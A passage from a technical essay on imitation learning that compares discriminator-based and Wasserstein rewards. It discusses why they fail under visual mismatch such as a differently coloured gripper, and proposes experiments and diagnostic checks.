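min over Γ: Σ Γ(x, y) · Γ(x′, y′) · |d(x, x′) − d(y, y′)|

Here x and x′ are two of the agent's observations, and y and y′ are two of the expert's. If the agent's gripper has the same wrong brightness in every frame, the brightness cancels out of d(x, x′), and the cue has no effect. But comparing only these internal distances also discards information that the task may need. If the expert visits positions 0, 1 and 3, an agent that visits 5, 6 and 8 has the same internal distances and a Gromov–Wasserstein distance of zero. So does an agent that visits the mirror image 0, 2 and 3. In the block task, an agent could therefore earn reward for the right pattern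 of movement in the wrong place.

### Learning a ground distance from random movement

In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) criticise the Euclidean distance for a different reason. Two states can have similar measurements even though the agent can't get from one to the other, like two points on opposite sides of a wall. A state farther away in a straight line may be better if a path leads from it to the expert's states. They argue that earlier imitation methods with Wasserstein critics overlooked this problem, which affects them because the gradient penalty ties their critics to the Euclidean distance.

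Their method, LWAIL, keeps the Euclidean distance but applies it to learned features. The features come from an *intention-conditioned value function* (ICVF), a network that estimates how often the agent will visit a state s₊ in the future if it starts in s and heads for a goal z:

V(s, s₊, z) = E[Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s₊)] ≈ φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

Here γ is the discount factor. The network represents the current state as a list of numbers φ(s), the future state as another list ψ(s₊), and the goal as a matrix T(z). Training requires pairs of successive states but no actions or rewards. Yang and colleagues used 10,000 transitions from random movement, 1% of the number the agent later collected while learning to imitate. They then froze φ and trained a critic on the features φ(s) and φ(s′) of successive states. An S-shaped function turned the critic's output into a reward between 0 and 1.

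They also offer a theorem to justify these features. Under the theorem, how often a goal-directed policy moves from s to s′ in a nearly deterministic environment is approximately a linear combination of the numbers in φ(s). But the coefficients in the proof depend on s and s′, so the theorem doesn't give one linear function that works for all transitions, and the support for the distance comes mainly from the experiments.

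In the main experiments, simulated robots learned to hop, run or walk from a single demonstration of 1,000 steps, with a million steps of practice. Scores are averaged over five training runs, on a scale where the demonstrators average about 106. WDAIL is an earlier Wasserstein critic that also uses the expert's actions. DIFO uses a diffusion model as its discriminator and doesn't use a Wasserstein distance. DACfO is Kostrikov and colleagues' discriminator-based method, modified to work without the expert's actions.

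| Method | One-legged hopper | Running robot | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWAIL | 108.84 | 90.40 | 106.51 | 90.53 | 99.07 |
| LWAIL without the learned features | 108.34 | 85.98 | 62.39 | 40.72 | 74.36 |
| DIFO | 98.50 | 78.62 | 99.43 | 93.47 | 92.51 |
| WDAIL | 107.72 | 38.30 | 126.07 | 87.59 | 89.92 |
| WDAIL with the learned features | 110.02 | 30.07 | 68.68 | 3.42 | 53.04 |
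| DACfO | 109.46 | 61.52 | 45.28 | 113.40 | 82.41 |
| GAIfO | 58.74 | 29.79 | 52.73 | 12.99 | 38.56 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison because only the features differ. The ICVF features raised the average from 74.36 to 99.07, almost entirely through the two walking tasks. They made no difference on the hopper, where the critic already did well with ordinary measurements. Two other kinds of learned features, both trained by contrasting similar and dissimilar states, also helped, but less, with averages of about 87.

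LWAIL's large lead over GAIfO is weaker evidence about Wasserstein distances. LWAIL used TD3, which reuses old experience, while GAIfO learns only from recent attempts. When Yang and colleagues replaced TD3 with PPO, which also learns only from recent attempts, LWAIL's average fell to 24.87, below GAIfO's 38.56. The learning algorithm could therefore explain much of GAIfO's low score. DACfO is a fairer comparison because it reuses experience too. It uses a discriminator and averaged 82.41, more than the Wasserstein critic achieved without the learned features. So replacing a discriminator with a critic didn't reliably help on these tasks.

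DIFO also came within seven points of LWAIL without using a Wasserstein distance. LWAIL's average varied by about five points when the researchers changed the amount of random data used for the features, and more data didn't improve it. The lead over DIFO may be real, but it is small compared with the 25 points that the features contributed.

Using better features to improve the ground distance between states apparently doesn't help every Wasserstein method. Adding the features to WDAIL lowered its average score from 89.92 to 53.04, and its score on the four-legged walker from 87.59 to 3.42. Yang and colleagues conclude that the features best suit their own combination of critic and learning algorithm.

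### Mazes with unfamiliar starting states

The maze experiments provide stronger evidence that the ground distance matters. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated ball to reach a target in two mazes and added random noise to its starting state, so that it began away from the demonstrated path. The noise level is its standard deviation.

| Noise level | Medium maze, learned features | Medium maze, ordinary measurements | Large maze, learned features | Large maze, ordinary measurements |
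|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144.59 | 117.91 | 156.68 | 148.25 |
| 0.2 | 143.42 | −17.00 | 157.04 | −11.11 |
| 0.5 | 135.12 | −16.98 | 157.06 | −11.13 |

The agent trained using the critic with ordinary measurements reached the target fairly well without noise, but failed completely in both mazes when noise was added. LWAIL's scores hardly changed. So a nonzero distance to the expert was not enough to guide an agent that started somewhere unfamiliar. The researchers also mapped the rewards in a smaller maze and found that the learned features made the rewards reflect the paths the ball could take.

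The results were less one-sided for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. LWAIL scored 34.76 with the learned features and 0.03 without them, but SMODICE, an earlier method based on a divergence rather than a Wasserstein distance, scored 44.44. As in the main experiments, the features made a much clearer difference than the Wasserstein distance did.

All of these tests used state measurements, not images, ranging from 4 numbers for the ball to 111 for the four-legged walker. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work. They did test a mismatch in the expert's body, using demonstrations from a running robot whose torso was half as long. LWAIL scored 24.31, about the same as SMODICE's 23.2 and far below LWAIL's 90.40 with a matching expert. However, the shorter body also changes how the robot moves, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of appearance.

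A distance based on what the agent can reach may be the wrong kind when the grippers differ in colour, because no sequence of motor commands turns the agent's dark gripper into the expert's light one. If the features represented reachability perfectly, every frame in the expert's video would be unreachable, even those where the block is somewhere the arm could put it. The real features might not represent colour, because the gripper is the same colour throughout the random training data. But for the same reason, the network has never processed a light gripper, so its features for the expert's frames are unpredictable. Dadashi and colleagues' image features, learned from demonstrations alone, would have the reverse problem, since their training would include only the expert's gripper.

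The best distance can also depend on the task, even when the measurements are clean. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) matches short stretches of a simulated robot's movement to several stretches of the expert's and uses derivatives from the simulator to improve the policy. One version used a Euclidean ground distance, and another used a cosine cost, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Which version did better depended on the robot. But the versions also turned distances into rewards differently, so the researchers don't attribute the difference in performance to the ground distance alone.

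A cosine cost computed on raw images would be unaffected by a lamp that brightened every pixel by the same factor, but a gripper of a different shade would still affect it because only some pixels would change.

### Transport rewards when the recordings look different

Li and colleagues ran the closest test with images, comparing RILIR with other methods in visually altered scenes. ROT, which uses a transport reward, and the discriminator-based method of Kostrikov and colleagues both performed much worse than RILIR. Randomly distorting the images during ROT's training helped only in some cases.

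A Wasserstein reward does not seem to ignore visual differences by itself. If it did, ROT, which uses one, should have coped much better with the altered scenes. RILIR's reward also includes a transport plan, so its advantage over ROT must come from something else, probably largely from its action-predicting features. Li and colleagues say that distances between raw images can't measure the similarity of the underlying states.

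But the experiment can't show how much a Wasserstein distance contributes to robustness. ROT also starts from a policy trained by behavioural cloning to copy the expert's actions, and it keeps drawing the agent back towards that policy, which could have helped or hurt in the altered scenes. The experiment also changed the background and the image as a whole, not the colour of the robot.

In *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested a transport reward on a real robot, with a much more obvious visual cue. The demonstration was a single video of a person's hand, and the learner was a four-fingered robot hand. The robot first replayed the person's fingertip positions as closely as its body allowed, then learned corrections through up to an hour of reinforcement learning. For the transport reward, a network pretrained on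 ordinary photographs converted the frames of the person's and robot's videos into features, and a transport plan matched the two sets.

This reward did about as well as Guzey and colleagues' own on sliding a sheet of paper, but it failed on opening a small music box. They attribute the difference to how much of the image each object fills. The sheet took up a large part of the image, so the appearance of the hand mattered little. The music box required a closer camera, and the difference between the two hands dominated the comparison. This fits the prediction from the brightness example that a distance can still guide the agent when the task changes the observation more than the cue does, but not when the cue's effect is much larger.

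The researchers' own reward leaves out the hand. A person names the object in words, such as "green music box", and existing vision programs find it and track points on it. The reward at each moment is the negative of the difference between the object's movement in the robot's video and in the person's. For the music box, the reward also included rotation and counted only the last five frames. With this reward, the robot opened the box in 6 of 10 attempts. The person who named the object determined what was relevant, rather than a measure of difference between the videos.

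But removing the hand was not enough. When the researchers applied a transport plan to the positions of the tracked points, the reward was inconsistent, because a point in one video could lie on a different part of the object from its counterpart in the other. Averaging the movement of all the points avoided this problem. The study shows that a visual cue can make a transport reward fail, but it didn't include a discriminator, so it doesn't show whether one would have failed sooner.

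A discriminator can also cope with visual differences if its features are suitable. In *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024) kept GAIfO's reward formula but changed how the agent learns its features. Their method makes two randomly altered versions of each stack of frames and trains the network to give both similar features. They chose the alterations to suit the expected difference in lighting or background. The method minimises a Jensen-Shannon divergence and did better than LAIfO, PatchAIL and DisentanGAIL, so a Wasserstein distance isn't necessary for handling such differences, at least when an engineer knows which ones to expect.

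### A comparison that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to give a Wasserstein critic and a discriminator the same deliberate difference in appearance while keeping everything else equal. Giammarino and colleagues' definition of *visual mismatch* would be a good basis for one. Under that definition, the expert and the agent have the same states, actions and physics, and only the function that turns a state into an image differs. In the block task, the experiment would render the same arm with a light gripper for the demonstrations and a dark one for the agent. The agent's body could still reproduce the expert's movements perfectly, so a physical limitation couldn't explain a failure.

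The experiment would compare a discriminator, a critic and a transport plan, each with matching and mismatched grippers. All agents would use the same learning algorithm and videos without actions, and their episodes would be of equal length. The discriminator would need the same gradient penalty as the critic, since otherwise any advantage for the critic might come from the penalty rather than the Wasserstein loss. Rescaling all rewards to the same spread would keep differences in their size from determining the result.

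Each reward would also need testing on two sets of features, one that includes the gripper's colour and one that doesn't. In a simulator, the second set could be the exact positions of the arm and the block. Varying the colour difference from barely visible to extreme would show whether the Wasserstein methods fail gradually, as the brightness example suggests, while the discriminator fails early. A lamp that comes on at different times in the two recordings would test whether a changing cue distorts the transport plan.

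Success rates alone wouldn't show why an agent failed, so the researchers should also use the reward to score a fixed set of rendered frames during training. In one group of frames the block would rise while the gripper stayed the same colour, and in another the gripper would change colour while the block stayed still. A useful reward should change a lot across the first group and little across the second.

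If the choice of measure is the main problem, the critic and the transport plan should still work with the mismatched gripper when they use the same features as the stalled discriminator. If the features are the main problem, all three should get worse when the features include colour and recover when they don't. The brightness example suggests a mixed result, in which the Wasserstein methods tolerate a small colour difference but need better features for a large one.

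## Whether a less confident discriminator gets the agent learning again

Before changing the features or the measure of difference, an engineer can try to make the discriminator less confident by training it less often, lowering its learning rate or penalising its gradient. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) gives the usual reason, which is that an overconfident discriminator leaves the policy without an informative reward. These changes should get the agent learning again if overconfidence causes the stall, but if it is only a symptom, the discriminator will become less accurate and the agent still won't improve.

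In a broad comparison, Orsini and colleagues tested seven ways to restrain the discriminator, including dropout, weight decay and a gradient penalty. These made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks but helped on harder ones. When nothing restrained the discriminator network itself, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

Chirra and colleagues found that restraining the discriminator can also worsen the agent's performance. On three small arcade games, where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL averaged 0.85 with an unrestrained discriminator. It averaged between 0.73 and 0.76 with weight decay, a gradient penalty or a bonus for uncertain outputs, and only 0.32 with spectral normalisation. The settings for these restraints came from Orsini and colleagues' study of robot control tasks, so they may not have suited the games.

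### Softer labels and the gripper

Some remedies lower the discriminator's confidence without giving it a reason to use the block. *Label smoothing*, for example, trains it to output 0.9 for expert frames and 0.1 for agent frames, instead of 1 and 0. The ideal score is then

D(s) = 0.1 + 0.8 · p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_agent(s))

If no expert frame shows a dark gripper, the fraction is 0 for every agent frame. The score is then 0.1 whether the block is on the table or in the air, so the reward is still constant.

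When the cue leaves some overlap, smoothing the labels can make learning harder. In the earlier odds example, the dark gripper pushed the scores of the good and the bad state close to zero, but their logits still differed by 2.77. With smoothed labels, the scores are 0.1032 and 0.1002, and the logits differ by only 0.03. The gap in the reward −log(1 − D) also shrinks slightly, from 0.0037 to 0.0033.

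Training the discriminator more slowly might work better. Until it relies fully on colour, it still makes errors that it could correct by using the height of the block. But if it learns colour first, slower training only delays the problem.

### A student that needed a higher learning rate

*TAD*, published in October 2026, describes a series of runs in which weakening the discriminator did not help. Its method, Trajectory-only Adversarial Distillation, trains a student policy to imitate a better teacher. Both are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the simulated task, an arm has to put an object on a plate. The student had already learned from other demonstrations and succeeded at some point during 26.2% of its attempts, compared with 93.8% for the teacher.

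The researchers recorded 1,280 attempts by the teacher and never added to them. In the first runs, the discriminator compared states and actions. Later it received only eight joint positions at a time, although the student still received images. The table shows the main runs in order.

| Run | Discriminator accuracy | Policy's learning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions, 100 discriminator updates per round | 0.998 | at most 0.00001 | 25.4% |
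| 8 updates per round, lower discriminator learning rate, smoothed labels | 0.7–0.8 | at most 0.00001 | about 26% |
| Reward for the task added, 20 updates per round | not reported | at most 0.00001 | 26.6% |
| Joint positions only, logit reward, weight decay, older attempts reused | about 0.78 | 0.000002 | 26.2% |
| Same discriminator recipe | not reported | 0.00005 | 68.8% |
| Previous run continued, with four passes over each batch | not reported | 0.00005 | 76.6% |

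Each exact percentage comes from 256 test attempts. The runs with low learning rates ended with between 65 and 68 successes, compared with 67 before training, so none had a noticeable effect. Reducing the discriminator's accuracy from 0.998 to between 0.7 and 0.8 ended the saturation but didn't improve the student. Adding a reward for actual success didn't help either, which suggests that something besides the discriminator was keeping the student from improving.

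The policy's learning rate is the most likely explanation. A method without a discriminator, in which the teacher scores each part of the student's actions, reached only 28.1% at the lowest learning rate but 81.6% at 0.00005. Two very different training signals therefore failed at a low learning rate and worked at a higher one.

These runs are not a controlled test, because several settings changed between most of them, the amount of training differed, and the researchers did not repeat the training with other random seeds. They also did not try the higher learning rate with the discriminator that had 0.998 accuracy. The results therefore leave open whether saturation would have stalled a student that could otherwise learn.

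Once the agent was learning, restraining the discriminator further still did little. The researchers continued training from the checkpoint with 68.8% success, and the branch with an added gradient penalty reached 69.1%. Making four passes over each batch of attempts, which changes only the policy's training, gave the best result, 76.6%.

In another run, the researchers replaced the reward with random noise, and the success rate during practice still peaked at 42%. A temporary rise in success during practice is therefore poor evidence of imitation. The 42% figure can't be compared with the test results, because the student's actions include random variation during practice.

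The way the program normalizes rewards may help explain such a peak. It adds up the rewards for each attempt, subtracts the average for a group of attempts at the same task, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards that are only random noise therefore produce updates as large as those from good rewards. In the block task, the subtraction would remove anything the gripper's colour contributed equally to every attempt, and the division would enlarge the remaining differences. If the discriminator had ignored the block, those differences would be mostly its errors.

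The finding about the learning rate can carry over to image-based discriminators, because a policy that changes too slowly will fail with any reward. The success of the later runs is less relevant to visual cues, because teacher and student had the same robot and joint positions do not include colour or the position of the object. In one test attempt, the student put the object on the plate and then picked it up again, and the discriminator had no direct way to detect the mistake.

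### Near-chance accuracy and passive play

In the TAD runs, the discriminator was still right more often than not. Sohm and colleagues trained a discriminator on their tabletop game that was close to guessing, yet the agent drifted into passive play. The discriminator's accuracy was 55–60%, and its loss was about 0.68, barely below the 0.693 it would get by always outputting 0.5. Its input was the game state (12 numbers for the positions and velocities of both pegs and the ball) and the players' commands.

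The agent had learned something, since it scored about 36% more goals than it conceded in matches against an agent trained by behavioural cloning. But when it played against a copy of itself, about 20% of games ended in a fault, with a peg in a goal, compared with 16% for behavioural cloning.

In the probe described earlier, the logit rose by only 0.09 as the peg came closer to the ball. An increase makes sense because the expert was trained with a reward for staying close to the ball, but the agent did not make use of this signal.

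A reward with a range of only 0.09 can still be useful. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) points out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the agent's best behaviour, but swapping the rewards of the two best states can. The reward's usefulness depends on how the 0.09 compares with the effect of everything else the discriminator responds to. For example, if the size of a command could move the logit by 2, the distance to the ball would have less than a twentieth of that effect.

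Sohm and colleagues suspected that command size separated expert from agent, which a second probe varying only command size would have tested. The agent's behaviour gives some reason to doubt their suspicion. A reward that strongly favoured small commands should have taught the agent to slow down, but the agent used the largest command on almost every step.

Pausing the discriminator's training whenever it became too accurate may also have restrained it too much. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for concern. When the discriminator comes from a set of relatively simple networks, a small measured difference between agent and expert doesn't guarantee similar performance. The paper gives that guarantee only when the true reward is a weighted sum of functions that the discriminator can represent.

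For example, suppose a discriminator for the block task receives only the gripper's position. An arm that makes all the expert's movements a few centimetres above the block could bring the discriminator's accuracy close to 50% without lifting the block. Accuracy near 50% therefore indicates success only if the discriminator can detect failure.

The lesson about weak discriminators doesn't depend on the kind of input, so it applies to images too. However, the possible cue here was the size of the agent's commands, which the agent could have changed, unlike the colour of a gripper. The discriminator also received the expert's commands, which a video would not contain.

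### Taking the positive examples from the robot itself

*PDM*, a study from November 2026, changes the expert data that the discriminator compares with the agent's. To make a humanoid robot move like a person, engineers first fit recorded human motion to the robot's skeleton. Simple fitting ignores physics, so the robot's feet may slide along the floor or sink into it, and a movement may require more than its motors can deliver. The simulated robot can't reproduce these errors under any policy, so, like the gripper's colour, they give the discriminator an easy way to recognise the expert's data.

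The method, Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching, trains two policies in the same simulator. A *tracking policy* earns a reward for staying close to the fitted human motion in each frame. A *task policy* must complete a task, such as climbing onto a box. The discriminator learns to distinguish the task policy's movements from the tracking policy's, and its output rewards the task policy for moving like the tracking policy. Since both policies control the same simulated robot, the discriminator can't use the fitting errors to tell them apart.

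The researchers compared this method with AMP, whose discriminator receives the fitted human motion directly, and with a version of AMP that uses a fixed recording of a trained tracking policy. They used 12 motion clips and three training runs per clip. They measured the discriminator's confidence as the average logit for the positive examples minus the average for the policy that learns from them.

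| Positive examples | Clips with a smaller logit gap than AMP | Clips with a lower tracking error than AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recording of a tracking policy | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Current movements of a tracking policy (PDM) | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

PDM had the smallest logit gap on every clip but followed the human motion better than AMP on only seven. For cartwheels and a series of kicks on two humanoids, the fixed recording gave the lowest error despite its larger logit gap. The gaps come from different discriminators, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to treat a small gap as a sign of good imitation.

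In a further experiment with a running clip, physically possible motion alone did not prevent saturation. The researchers froze a trained tracking policy and varied the noise in its actions, while keeping the task policy's action noise at 0.05. Without noise in the tracking policy, the two average logits first approached each other and then moved far apart, much as they did with AMP. With more noise they stayed closer together, and at 0.05 the discriminator's loss was about 0.69, the value for random guessing. However, the task policy followed the human motion most accurately when the tracking policy's noise was 0.03. At 0.1, the tracking policy failed every time and the logits moved apart again.

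According to the researchers, a tracking policy without noise visits a narrow set of states, which the discriminator can overfit. The noise may also have removed another cue, since the discriminator can recognize the task policy by its jitter if only that policy's movements are jittery. The logits were closest when the noise levels were equal, which fits this second explanation, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

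The researchers also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. Without noise, a few inputs dominated the discriminator's output. At a noise level of 0.05, the contributions were spread most evenly across joints, body parts and time steps. A more even spread reduces the risk that one artefact determines the score, but it does not show that the inputs are useful, and imitation was most accurate at a different noise level.

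The strongest evidence against relying on the discriminator's confidence came from a test that also rewarded the tracking policy for resembling the task policy. The researchers tried six weights for this reward, and the discriminator's reward always ended near 0.69, the value of −log(1 − D) when the discriminator can't tell the two policies apart (D = 0.5). But when resemblance was the tracking policy's only reward, both policies failed, because they could reach that value by matching each other without following the human motion.

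In tests on a real 42-kilogram humanoid, the task policies walked, crawled, climbed stairs without terrain sensors and did a forward flip. One policy climbed onto platforms 40 and 56 centimetres high, although the human motion was for the lower height. AMP did not learn the climb or the flip in simulation. When the humanoid trained with AMP had to get up from the floor, it got stuck with its head supporting its body.

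These tests show that PDM's reward can guide demanding movements, but not how much the smaller logit gap contributed. The policies also received rewards for the tasks themselves, and AMP may have been at a disadvantage in the robot tests. It learned some tasks poorly in that setup, which is why the researchers had used different software for the 12-clip comparison.

The discriminator took measurements of the robot's body as input, such as joint angles and velocities, not images. For the block task, the equivalent would be to repeat the expert's movements with the agent's own arm and film the result, so that both sets of videos showed a dark gripper. But PDM's tracking policy can learn to reproduce movements only because the human recordings provide a target position for each body part. A video of the expert doesn't provide these targets directly, so the engineer would first have to extract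 them from the images.

### Checks that tell the causes apart

The three studies describe similar failures that may have different causes. The reward may be uninformative because the discriminator is too confident, or because it is too weak to detect what matters. The policy may also be unable to learn from a good reward. As Michaud and colleagues note, an agent's failed attempts don't show whether the learned reward or the algorithm that trains the policy is at fault. The following checks, described for the block task, help tell these causes apart.

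| Check | Revealing result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same policy with the true reward in a simulator | The arm still fails | The policy's training is at fault |
| Train with a constant reward, then with random noise | The arm does as well as with the discriminator | The discriminator's reward adds nothing |
| Score demonstrations kept out of training | Scores are much lower than for the training demonstrations | The discriminator has memorised its examples |
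| Change only the gripper's colour, then only the block's height | Colour changes the reward more than height | The discriminator relies on the visual cue |
| Train a new, unrestrained discriminator on the same recordings | It separates them easily, but the restrained one doesn't | Restraint is hiding a difference |
| Pause the policy and keep training the discriminator | Rewards for the same behaviour keep changing | The reward is unstable |

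It makes sense to train the arm with the true reward first, because if it can't learn from that, its failure with the discriminator is weak evidence that the discriminator is at fault. On a real robot, where the true reward may not be available, another trusted signal can replace it, as the teacher's scores did in the TAD experiments. A run with the true reward also gives a reference for healthy training. In Chirra and colleagues' comparison on a simulated running robot, the policy trained with GAIL's reward kept choosing actions more randomly than the one trained with the true reward.

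The constant reward should have the same sign as the discriminator's reward because, as Kostrikov and colleagues described, the sign can bias the agent towards long or short attempts. If the control used a negative constant, the agent would try to end its attempts early, and the discriminator's reward would look better than it is.

Changing one feature at a time can reveal that the discriminator relies on a gripper colour shared by all the demonstrations, which held-out demonstrations can't reveal. Pausing the policy's updates tests whether the same behaviour keeps earning similar rewards. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) applied this second check to AMP's discriminator. Large changes in reward mean that the policy has to learn from a moving target.

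Michaud and colleagues show how to probe an image-based reward. They trained networks to predict the score in simple games, then blurred one part of the image at a time to see which parts affected the prediction. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the network relied mostly on the score display. They also made artificial images to test more specific ideas. In a game where the agent had to reach a goal square, the network predicted a reward of nearly 1 when they removed the goal from the image. In training, the goal had disappeared only when the agent covered it.

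But a reward that relies on the wrong feature can still train a fairly good policy. After Michaud and colleagues removed the score display from Seaquest, the network's predictions became much noisier. An agent trained with those predictions still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained with the true reward. The network had learned from the true reward, whereas a discriminator learns to tell an expert from an agent, so a discriminator that relies on a cue might do worse.

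A probe can show that the discriminator responds to the gripper's colour, but not that the colour caused the stall. To show that, the engineer would have to train the arm again with matching grippers in both sets of recordings and change nothing else.
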